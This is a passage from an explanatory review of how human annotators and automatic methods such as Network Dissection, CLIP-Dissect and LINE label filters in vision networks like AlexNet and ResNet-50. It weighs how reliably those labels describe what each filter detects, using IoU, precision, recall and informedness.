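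The training data does change the kinds of name that filters get. The scene network had more filters for objects and scenes, and the ImageNet network had more for parts, simple elements and colours. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested how well combinations of filters could locate the outlined parts in PASCAL-Part. On a scale where 100 is perfect, conv5 scored 24.2 in their own network, 23.2 in an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet and 18.1 in one trained on scenes. The two experts would probably have given even fewer part names to filters in a scene network, so the choice of network does not explain why they gave so few.

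The number of judges can explain only part of the gap. In the 2017 study, there were three workers' phrases to choose from for each filter, while most of the experts' answers came from one person. But the two experts agreed fairly often. If the questions they shared were typical, counting a filter as named whenever either expert named it would have left at least 67 per cent of the pairs unnamed. Adding a third expert who agreed with them equally often would still have left at least 57 per cent unnamed.

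Crowd workers may also be more lenient than experts. Their errors would raise the number of named filters only if they leaned in one direction, for example if workers habitually left doubtful images unmarked. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; the $720 study, also titled *Beyond Top Activations*) found that Mechanical Turk raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time when asked whether a picture showed a clear concept such as a lizard. Random errors at that rate would make a theme that fitted 80 per cent of the images appear to fit only 72 per cent, so the filter would tend to fail the 2014 test.

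No one seems to have compared experts with crowd workers at naming filters. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) included both expert and lay participants, but they chose between pictures and didn't have to name anything. The experts' shaded crops also contained more to distract them than the 2014 workers' cut-outs did, and the effect of this difference is untested.

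### What a lower share means, and newer networks

A protocol that leaves fewer filters unnamed does not necessarily produce better names. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), perhaps the most common way to check a proposed name is to show it to people with the filter's top images and measure what fraction of those images contain the concept. A filter named "dog" could score well on this test even if it ignores most dogs. All three AlexNet studies have this limitation.

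Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested more recent networks without asking participants to name anything. Participants saw two sets of nine reference images that characterised a filter or similar unit, with two further pictures between them. They had to pick the picture that strongly activated the unit, and guessing would be right half the time. A person can therefore do well on a filter whose pattern has no word, and neither vocabulary nor a rule such as seven in ten affects the result. The study found that scale alone did not make the units easier to interpret, which gives little reason to expect that a larger network's filters would be easier to name under any of the protocols in the table.

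## What do automatic labelling methods do with filters that match no concept?

Automatic methods can label a whole layer in minutes or hours, even one far too large for annotators. Some leave a filter unlabelled if no concept matches it with at least a minimum score. Network Dissection, the earliest of these methods, leaves 157 of the 256 conv5 filters in a scene-trained AlexNet unlabelled for this reason. Several newer methods assign every filter the best available phrase, however poor the fit, so even filters that match no concept get a label.

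### How Network Dissection scores a filter

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a filter's activation maps with pictures in which people have marked where things are. The researchers merged five collections of these pictures into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole picture.

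Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe the procedure for each filter:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and collect the filter's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the filter's responses exceed, counting every position in every picture.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture, filling in the values between positions smoothly, and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the filter's mask.
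4. Calculate how well the mask overlaps with the pixels of each concept.
5. Label the filter with the concept that overlaps best, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The program adds up the pixels over all pictures before dividing:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them)

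Suppose that Broden had only three pictures and the concept was "wheel":

| Picture | Mask pixels | Wheel pixels | In both | In at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Bicycle | 4 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 8 | 37 |

The IoU is 8 / 37 = 0.22, well above the threshold. Adding a picture of a car park with 163 wheel pixels, none of them in the mask, lowers the score to 8 / 200 = 0.04, right at the threshold. Each wheel that a filter misses therefore lowers its score, but annotators who look only at its top images never see those wheels.

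The fixed size of the mask limits how high a score can go, so a pass mark of 0.04 is stricter than it seems. If a concept covers 10 per cent of the area and the mask covers 0.5 per cent, even a mask that lies entirely on the concept has an IoU of only 0.05. No filter can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of the area.

### How many filters pass

MIT CSAIL, where researchers developed the method, published results for conv5 in a scene-trained AlexNet. Of the layer's 256 filters, 99 pass, or 39 per cent. These match only 61 different concepts because some filters share one, such as the six that match "tree". Of the 99 labels, 51 are objects, 36 textures, five scenes, four parts, two materials and one a colour.

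The 157 filters that fail also appear on the list with their best matches, such as "wood" with an IoU of 0.01. No clear gap separates the filters that pass from those that fail. The scores of ten failing filters round to 0.04, and those of another 62 round to 0.03. A pass mark of 0.025 would label 171 filters and cut the unlabelled share from 61 to 33 per cent, without any change to the network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that other pass marks changed the number of labelled filters but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

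People named many more filters than the program did. In the 2017 human study, raters accepted a phrase for 194 conv5 filters of a scene-trained AlexNet. If the published list refers to the same network, at least 95 of those filters failed the automatic test.

One reason a filter may match no concept is that the labelling vocabulary lacks the right one. A filter that responds perfectly to something absent from Broden either gets no label or gets the name of something that overlaps with it. The outputs of a classifier's last layer give an idea of how much the vocabulary is missing, because the correct label for each output is the name of its category. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, compared these names with Broden for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Only 267 of the 365 names are in Broden, so Network Dissection could not have labelled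 the other 98 outputs correctly.

Network Dissection can also miss the correct name even when its vocabulary includes it. It found the correct name for only 44 per cent of the 267 outputs that had one available. In a similar case from the human study, people called a conv4 filter "windows" and the program chose "chequered", although Broden has a concept for window panes.

The program's labels seem particularly weak for textures. When raters voted on its labels for conv5 filters that people had been able to name, 71 per cent of the votes were positive, compared with 91 per cent for the human phrases. For textures, the figures were 39 and 96 per cent. Since textures make up more than a third of the labels on the published list, some of the 99 labelled filters probably have labels that people would reject.

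For larger networks, Zhou, Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts rather than labelled filters. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and AlexNet. ResNet-152 ranked first partly because its last block has eight times as many filters as AlexNet's conv5. VGG-16 had the most concepts per filter. The researchers also tripled conv5 to 768 filters in a modified AlexNet and found many more concepts, with almost no change in accuracy. Increasing conv5 to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few more.

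### Mixing the filters at random

With 1,197 concepts available, almost any pattern of responses might match one. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet. They replaced each of the 256 activation maps with a weighted sum of all 256, using a random rotation to set the weights. With only two maps, A and B, a 45-degree rotation would produce 0.71A + 0.71B and 0.71B − 0.71A. If A marks cars and B marks grass, the first mixture marks both. Reversing the rotation recovers the original maps exactly, so mixing loses no information.

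The mixed maps matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original ones. Smaller rotations had smaller effects, and the drop also occurred in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. To check that the mixed maps were still useful, the researchers retrained the layers above them in a network that classifies scenes into 365 categories. The network reached an accuracy of 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining on unmixed maps.

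Single filters match nameable concepts much more often than arbitrary mixtures do, so the length of Broden's concept list alone does not explain most of the matches. It could explain some of them, since about 12 concepts would remain after mixing if the layer started with the 61 on the published list. The accuracy figures also show that a layer can lose most of its labels and still support almost equally accurate classification, so the lack of a label is not evidence that a filter is useless.

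### Combining concepts into formulas

Some filters match no single concept well but do match a combination. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to find such combinations by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In their opening example, a filter scores 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river" and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

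There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses a shortcut called beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the best few, extends each of those with one more concept in every possible way, and keeps the best few again. It repeats this until the formulas reach a length that the user set beforehand, as *CoSy* (2024), a paper on testing filter labels, explains. The limit is usually about three concepts.

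The limit on formula length affects how many filters pass. Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best possible score, because the shorter ones remain available. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, point out that without a limit the best IoU would approach 1. Every filter would then pass, but with a formula too long to be useful to a reader.

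Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it never returns to a combination that it discarded early. La Rosa and Gilpin developed the first search that is guaranteed to find the best one, and used it to check beam search on the Broden concepts:

| Network | Filters for which beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU for these filters, beam search | Average IoU for these filters, best formula |
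| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The improvements are small, but many scores are close to 0.04, the threshold below which La Rosa and Gilpin also consider a filter uninterpretable. Regrouping the same three words raised one filter's score to that threshold, from 0.036 with "(table OR sink) AND white" to 0.040 with "(white AND table) OR sink".

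Formulas can make up for a missing concept only when a combination of existing concepts describes it. If Broden had no label for "zebra", "horse AND striped" might work, but no formula could describe an object unlike anything in the collection. The standard formulas also describe only a filter's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead searches for separate formulas for several ranges of response.

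### Choosing from 20,000 words

CLIP-Dissect can use any list of words as its vocabulary because it does not need pictures annotated with concepts. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when a picture and a text belong together. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any picture.

CLIP first scores every picture in a collection against every word in the vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The program then records the filter's average response to each picture and picks the word whose scores best match those responses. The matching rule that worked best uses the filter's top 100 images. It ranks a word higher for fitting these images and lower for fitting the top images of other filters in the layer, so a vague word that fits everything is less likely to be chosen.

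Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, whereas Network Dissection took more than four hours. With ImageNet's 1,000 category names as the vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95 per cent of the network's final outputs. With the same Broden words and pictures as Network Dissection, it was right 58 per cent of the time on the 267 scene categories.

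Averaging the activation map discards information about where in the picture the filter responded, which makes simple patterns harder to label. In the first layer of ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a filter that probably detects only stripes. It also gave the label "music" to a filter for which human annotators had found no clear concept.

### Inventing new labels

Even 20,000 words may not include the right one, and many filters need a phrase. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a language model to propose phrases and an image generator to test them. The program starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet category names, five that excite the filter strongly and five chosen at random. In each round:

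- the language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new phrase
- the image generator makes five pictures of it
- the program adds the phrase to the scoreboard, with the filter's average response to the pictures as its score

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more phrase that summarises the top three. LINE then returns whichever phrase has the highest score.

For one filter, the program started with names including "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". Across six networks, four of them convolutional, an average of 25 per cent of the winning labels were not in the starting vocabulary. This suggests that a fixed list often lacks the best label, even when it contains the categories the network has learned.

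The researchers compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect on 100 filters per network, using the CoSy benchmark. CoSy measures how well a filter's response separates generated pictures of its label from other pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Network and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 |
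| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.94 | 0.89 |

This comparison favours LINE because LINE chooses labels by their effect in generated pictures, and the benchmark tests those labels with pictures from the same generator. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. LINE also has trouble with polysemantic filters, which respond to several things, because its search can settle on one and miss the rest.

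A filter's top images also often share something irrelevant. If a filter responds to cartons and many of its top images show cats in cartons, a program may label it "cat". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address this in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* by finding a look-alike for each top image, which is a picture that CLIP rates as very similar but that activates the filter less strongly than average. If the look-alikes also contain cats, the filter can't be responding to cats.

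The method then removes whatever the two pictures have in common. Let p be CLIP's list of numbers for a top image and n the list for its look-alike, both scaled to length 1. The program calculates

v = p − γ (p · n) n

where p · n measures how similar the two lists are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. It averages v over 30 top images, giving more weight to those with stronger responses, and chooses the label whose own list is closest to the result. The candidates are about 21,000 ImageNet category names, to which the researchers can add phrases from a model that looks at both sets of pictures and describes the difference.

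A method without look-alikes labelled one ResNet-50 filter "resort area", while Contrastive Semantic Projection labelled it "thatch palm", a tree common at resorts. The researchers tested such labels by generating pictures of what they describe and measuring the filter's average response as a share of its maximum. With the category names alone, Contrastive Semantic Projection reached 34 per cent in ResNet-50 and 37 per cent in ResNet-101, compared with 31 and 36 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. With the extra phrases, both methods improved by four to eight points. These results are for the 200 filters with the highest average response in each network, which may be easier or harder to label than the rest.

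Removing too much can also spoil a good label. In a test on features from another type of network, the look-alikes for pictures of elephants were other animals from the same habitat, so the program removed most of what identifies an elephant as an animal. It returned "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ at 0.5 instead of 1, it returned "African elephant".

### Which methods can leave a filter unlabelled

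LINE, Contrastive Semantic Projection and the standard version of CLIP-Dissect always return their highest-scoring phrase, so they would label every filter even in a layer of random noise. Bouanani and colleagues report that CLIP-Dissect labelled a ResNet-101 filter "miniature schnauzer" although generated pictures of that dog produced almost no response. A rule requiring a minimum response would have left this filter unlabelled.

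Methods that can decline leave very different shares of filters without a label:

| Method | Condition for a label | Filters left unlabelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection | IoU above 0.04 | 61% of conv5 in a scene-trained AlexNet |
| CLIP-Dissect with a cutoff | Similarity score above 0.16 | 30% in ResNet-18, 22% in ResNet-50 |
| FALCON | Several criteria for a clear explanation | About 80% |

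FALCON, an earlier method, also used look-alike pictures. Bouanani and colleagues report that only about 20 per cent of filters met its criteria, partly because many responded to several distinct concepts, and that its developers turned to groups of filters instead.

The CLIP-Dissect cutoff is based on human judgement. Two evaluators looked at the top ten images for each of 500 randomly chosen filters and scored each filter's label 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one. The labels averaged 0.66. Oikarinen and Weng then chose the lowest cutoff at which the remaining labels averaged at least 0.75. The rejected labels averaged 0.53, so the cutoff discards many reasonable labels along with the bad ones. A higher target would have left more filters unlabelled.

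### How often people accept the labels

The largest set of ratings comes from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which crowd workers rated CLIP-Dissect's labels for 2,048 ResNet-50 filters. Workers agreed or strongly agreed that the label fitted the filter's top ten images in 65.2 per cent of the ratings, disagreed in 20.1 per cent and were neutral in the rest.

Workers also rated 4,505 units that the researchers had trained to match a given phrase, and agreed with the phrase in 76.4 per cent of cases. The rate for ordinary filters was only 11 percentage points lower.

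Some of this agreement may come from lenient raters. In a similar crowd study by Oikarinen and Weng, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, and words picked at random from the vocabulary averaged 2.61. A rater who recognised every random word as unrelated would have given most of them a 1.

Like the human studies of AlexNet, these ratings cover only top images, so they can't reveal that a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a filter that responds only to pets. Suppose the collection has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The filter responds to the first three. All three show animals, so "animal" fits the top images as well as "pet" does, and raters would have no reason to reject it. IoU does distinguish the two labels, because "pet" scores 3 / 3 = 1 and "animal" scores 3 / 6 =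 0.5.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng devised two tests for any measure of label quality. They took a correct label and either removed it from half of the pictures it applied to, which makes the concept too narrow, or added it to random other pictures until it applied to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a measure had to do this for more than 90 per cent of filters, and only five of 18 did, including IoU and correlation. One measure that failed was the share of top images that fit the label, which never fell when the label became too broad.

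The separation score in the CoSy benchmark also fails, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore calculated the correlation between a filter's responses to real pictures and a CLIP-like model's estimate of how well the label fits each picture. On the four ResNets, the correlations averaged 0.04 to 0.08 for LINE's labels and 0.02 to 0.04 for CLIP-Dissect's. Low correlations are expected when most pictures contain nothing that a filter responds to, and noise in the model's estimates lowers them further. Still, at a correlation of 0.08, the estimated fit of the label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in a filter's responses. Bouanani and colleagues obtained higher correlations on the filters and features they selected, but an older method, Linear Explanations, scored higher (0.28) than Contrastive Semantic Projection (0.24).

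## Does a name mean that the filter detects the thing it is named after?

A filter's name often describes only its strongest responses. Researchers who looked beyond the images that activate each filter most strongly found far fewer filters that detect what they are named after.

To test a name, they treat the filter as a detector. They choose a cut-off, count every image with a response above it as a detection, and calculate:

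- precision, the share of detections that really show the thing
- recall, the share of images showing the thing that the filter detects
- the false-alarm rate, the share of images without the thing that the filter detects anyway

Suppose that a collection has 1,000 pictures of wheels, and a filter detects 100 pictures, 90 of them with wheels. Its precision is 90 per cent, but its recall is only 9 per cent. Showing people a filter's top images measures precision at a very high cut-off and leaves recall unknown. (The terms can be confusing, because *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats the label as a prediction of the filter's response, and so uses "recall" for what most other papers here call precision.)

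### What people saw in generated pictures

Gale and colleagues tested names in two ways, both mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The first experiment used the synthetic pictures they had made for each filter. It covered all 256 conv5 filters, half the units in the first fully connected layer (fc6), and nearly all the 1,000 outputs. A unit in a fully connected layer gives one number per image instead of an activation map, so it is not a filter, but the same tests apply to it.

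Five or six paid volunteers judged each set of 100 pictures. They said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, gave it a simple name, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". They learned from practice examples to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Filters or units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, names that matched the top photograph |
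| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The 4.3 per cent is 11 of the 256 conv5 filters. If volunteers had answered "yes" at random 21.7 per cent of the time, only about two filters would have reached 80 per cent, so most of the 11 probably did not get there by chance.

The wording of the question explains some of the gap between this figure and the human studies that used photographs. Of the 194 conv5 filters with accepted phrases in the 2017 study, 43 were named after a colour, texture or material, which would have counted as "no" here. But another 114 were named after objects, and the drop from 114 to 11 seems too large to be explained by that network's having been trained on scenes.

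Generated pictures are also harder to recognise than photographs. The output layer indicates roughly how much harder, since every output stands for a known category but only 59.3 per cent passed. If the test missed conv5 filters at the same rate, the corrected share would still be only about 7 per cent.

Even when people agreed on a filter's name, the name often predicted its response to photographs poorly. For about two-thirds of the 11 conv5 filters, the name did not match the category of the photograph with the strongest response. Everyone saw dogs in one filter's pictures, and its top photograph was a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average response was "monitor".

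### The Monarch butterfly unit

In the second experiment, Gale and colleagues recorded how 233 conv5 filters and 4,977 units in the first two fully connected layers responded to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. They compared several measures of how closely the responses of each filter or unit follow a single ImageNet category.

In a 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues counted a filter as a detector if 75 per cent of its top 60 images shared a common theme. Gale and colleagues based a measure on this rule, calculating the largest share of a filter's top 60 photographs that came from any one category. One unit in fc6 scored 0.98 because 59 of its top 60 photographs were of Monarch butterflies, which makes it a Monarch detector under the 2014 rule.

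But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a cut-off just below the top 60 gives a recall of only 5 per cent. The responses to the other 1,182 are spread over the whole range, and 72 of them produce no response.

A lower cut-off catches more Monarchs, but also more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall − false-alarm rate

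A perfect detector scores 1, and one that responds equally often whether or not the thing is present scores 0. The Monarch unit scores 0.82 at its best cut-off, but about 99 per cent of the photographs above that cut-off show something other than a Monarch.

The paper calls this 99 per cent a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of detections that are wrong, not the share of non-Monarchs that are detected. It is so high mainly because Monarchs are rare. Since 72 Monarchs produce no response, recall can't exceed 94 per cent, so an informedness of 0.82 means that at most about 12 per cent of other photographs are above the cut-off. That is still up to about 86,000 of the 720,000, compared with fewer than 1,200 Monarchs. A unit that stays below the cut-off for nearly nine in ten irrelevant images can therefore still be wrong in almost all of its detections.

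A perfect detector would respond more strongly to every member of a category than to any other image, and none of the filters or units came close. The best was a unit in the second fully connected layer, also for Monarchs, but only 8 per cent of Monarch photographs drew a stronger response from it than every non-Monarch photograph did.

A measure based on averages gave a much rosier picture. It compares the mean response to a category, A, with the mean response to everything else, B:

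selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B)

In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9. A unit that gives zero for most images can easily score high, because B is then tiny and even a modest A brings the score close to 1.

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks like AlexNet do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. But their measures can underrate filters for broad concepts. ImageNet splits dogs into more than 100 breeds, so a flawless dog filter could have dogs in all of its top 60 images and still fail because no breed made up 75 per cent of them. ImageNet also assigns each photograph to only one category, so if a bus filter responds to a bus in the background of a picture of something else, the response counts as a false alarm.

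The first problem is smaller in their check of two 2014 networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, where they plotted responses to three bus categories (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). They chose the filters with the highest IoU for "bus" in Network Dissection:

| Network and training data | Precision in top 60 | Mean response, buses | Mean response, other images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.00 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
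| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

All three filters respond more strongly to buses on average, but none would pass the 2014 rule. A filter can evidently have a high IoU without a high share of matching top images, or the reverse.

### Thirty-four parts or fifty-nine

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the AlexNet from their annotation experiment. They checked whether its conv5 filters could find the 105 object parts outlined in PASCAL-Part, counting every instance of a part and every false detection.

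The researchers counted every peak in a filter's activation map as a detection, however weak. Since a receptive field is usually much larger than a part, they trained a small program to turn each peak into a box of the right size and position. A detection was correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the real part. They calculated average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

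The researchers also tested combinations of filters, since one might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle. A search program started with 200 random combinations. In each of 100 rounds, it kept the better ones, mixed them and made small changes. The chosen combinations had 19 filters on average. Using all 256 filters at once did much worse because irrelevant filters added false detections.

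The test also made detection easier by showing the filters only crops of the right kind of object, taken from photographs that the network had trained on. Even so, only 34 parts reached an average precision of 30, the level at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues considered a part "somewhat reliably detected".

| Test | Parts that passed, out of 105 |
| --- | --- |
| Combined filters reach an average precision above 30 | 34 |
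| Annotators recognise the part in a filter's top ten images | 59 |
| Combined filters find more than half of the instances, ignoring false detections | 71 |

Only 24 parts passed both the first test and the annotators' test. Annotators missed ten parts that had passed the first test, mostly because of how the parts were named. Four were torsos, which people preferred to call "back" or "belly", and four were views such as the left side of a bus. Another 35 parts that annotators had recognised lacked a good detector, even when filters were combined.

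The 71 parts in the last row help explain why. At least 37 of them had filters that found most instances but fell short on average precision, so these filters must also have responded to many other places in the pictures.

Larger parts also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score across all parts. The combined filters scored 72 for a horse's torso and less than 7 for its ear. Some small parts still scored well, such as a person's head, for which a single filter scored 58. The position requirement may be too strict for the smallest parts, because a box that is off by a few pixels can miss an ear. VGG-16, a deeper network, averaged 26.1 over all parts, only slightly above AlexNet's 24.2.

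### How often a labelled unit responds to other things

The best figures on false alarms for a more recent network come from two papers on ResNet50V2, a 2016 revision of ResNet-50. The figures cover 64 units in a fully connected layer near the output, not convolutional filters. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained the network to recognise ten kinds of scene. For each unit, a program compared the images that activated it most with those that activated it least, and searched about two million Wikipedia categories for a label that separated the two groups.

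The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network. They confirmed a label if at least 80 per cent of its images activated the unit, regardless of how many other images did. Twenty labels passed, including "building", which illustrates the weakness of the rule. On a further set of images, the unit responded to 81 per cent of those found by searching for "building" and to 73 per cent of the rest, and its responses to the two groups did not differ significantly.

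*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how the number of false alarms changes with the cut-off. In the table below, cut-offs are percentages of the unit's maximum response, and a central reservation is the strip between the two sides of a main road.

| Label (units) | Images of the label, any response | Other images, any response | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
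| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central reservation (43) | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Building (0) | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Buffet (62) | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Skyscraper (54) | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper (22, 54 and 63 together) | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 2023 paper describes the figures for any response as figures for responses above 80 per cent of the maximum. If the later table is correct, this description must be wrong, because only 2.9 per cent of other images activate the central-reservation unit above even 60 per cent.

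A high cut-off removes most false alarms, but it may lower recall and cannot raise it. The 2024 paper calls the share of other images above a cut-off the label's error margin, and suggests that users could judge from it how far to trust a detection. For the buffet unit at the 20 per cent cut-off, the paper concludes that a detection would be wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases.

As with the Monarchs, the chance that a detection is wrong depends not only on the error margin but also on recall and on how common the thing is. Suppose that one image in 100 shows a buffet and that all of these exceed the cut-off. For every buffet detected, about 12 other images would also exceed it, so 12 detections in 13 would be wrong.

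The margins also depend on which images are used. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, after crowd workers had filled in missing annotations. Many margins fell, but the margin for buffets at the 20 per cent cut-off doubled to 25.8 per cent.

### Useful evidence from imperfect detectors

Defenders of labels can accept most of these numbers. The next layer combines a filter's response with hundreds or thousands of others, so the response only has to make some answers more likely, not determine by itself whether an image shows a butterfly.

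The Monarch unit identifies Monarchs very well when it responds most strongly. Monarchs appear in 59 of the 60 photographs with the strongest responses, although other photographs outnumber them by 580 to 1 in the whole collection. A very strong response is therefore almost conclusive evidence of a Monarch, but a weak one doesn't settle whether the photograph shows one. Combining units also improves detection. In the skyscraper rows, requiring three units to respond together cuts false alarms from 70 to 29 per cent and loses few skyscrapers.

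Gale and colleagues accept that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown features more common in Monarchs than in other categories, and that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. Low recall may also mean that the label is too broad. A unit that responded only to Monarchs with open wings would miss many Monarchs, but "Monarch with open wings" would describe it exactly.

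*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) gives the most detailed defence of a single label, though for a simpler pattern. Cammarata and colleagues studied a filter in an early layer of InceptionV1 that they believe detects curves at a particular angle. Without seeing the filter's responses, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The images that produced strong responses reliably contained a curve. The filter also responded to drawings of curves, at up to 24 standard deviations above its average response, so it was not merely responding to something that tends to accompany curves in photographs.

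Strong responses were extremely rare, however, and most of the images that Cammarata had classed as curves seemed to produce a weak response or none. The researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve, arguing that errors in the hand labels would dominate it. Faint curves are hard to judge by eye, and some images marked "unrelated" turned out to contain a curve.

Instead, they weighted each response by its strength, on the grounds that a strong response has more influence on later layers. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the filter's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. This is good evidence that the label fits, but a curve is much simpler to detect than a bus, and the remaining 45 per cent could have other explanations.

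Whether the strongest responses matter most to the classifier is something that researchers can measure. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each filter in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then calculated how much of a filter's total effect came from its top images:

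| Images included | Average share of the filter's effect |
| --- | --- |
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10 per cent | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images counts for eight or nine times as much as an average image, so strong responses matter more. But these images are so few that nearly all of the effect comes from images an annotator would never see. The shares may understate the importance of strong responses, because the calculation adds up changes in either direction, so thousands of tiny fluctuations can make a large total.

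A filter can also respond weakly to things unlike those it responds to most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng describe one filter in ResNet-50's last block that responds to various kinds of bird at all activation levels, so "bird" would be a fair name at any cut-off. Another responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

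## Which filters respond to the background, and does the classifier rely on them?

Few filters in an object classifier have background labels, but object classifiers still lose accuracy when an object's surroundings change. Labelling studies count filters, while most studies of reliance on the background alter the image and record the whole network's output, so they do not show which filters were responsible for the change.

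### Surroundings for one classifier, content for another

Whether grass is background depends on what the classifier has to recognise. The grass around a cow is background for a network that identifies animals, but for one that identifies scenes, grass is part of what makes a picture a pasture or a golf course. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues expected a scene-trained AlexNet to learn fewer object parts, partly because patches of water and sky help it to recognise a beach.

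In their own AlexNet, trained to recognise objects, 3 per cent of the annotators' answers for conv5 were background names. The background filters were consistent across classes. For example, a filter that responds to grass does so for most classes that people usually photograph outdoors. Filters for object parts were less consistent. One responds to wheels, legs or paws, depending on the class.

This consistency suggests that only a few filters account for the 3 per cent, which is about 123 of the 4,096 answers. Roughly 11 of the 16 classes are outdoor, so a dozen filters that each had a background name in all of those classes would account for all 123. The 3 per cent excludes filters that respond where an object meets its surroundings, such as the top of a train with the sky above it, because the annotators put these under "other".

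### Grass, sky, road and water during training

MIT CSAIL published Network Dissection results for conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet from both early and late in training. In the early results, 88 filters passed the test for a label, compared with 99 in the late results. The table gives the number of filters whose best match was one of four kinds of surroundings, first among those that passed and then among all filters, regardless of score.

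| Concept | Early, passed | Early, any score | Late, passed | Late, any score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass | 10 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| Sky | 9 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Road | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Water | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
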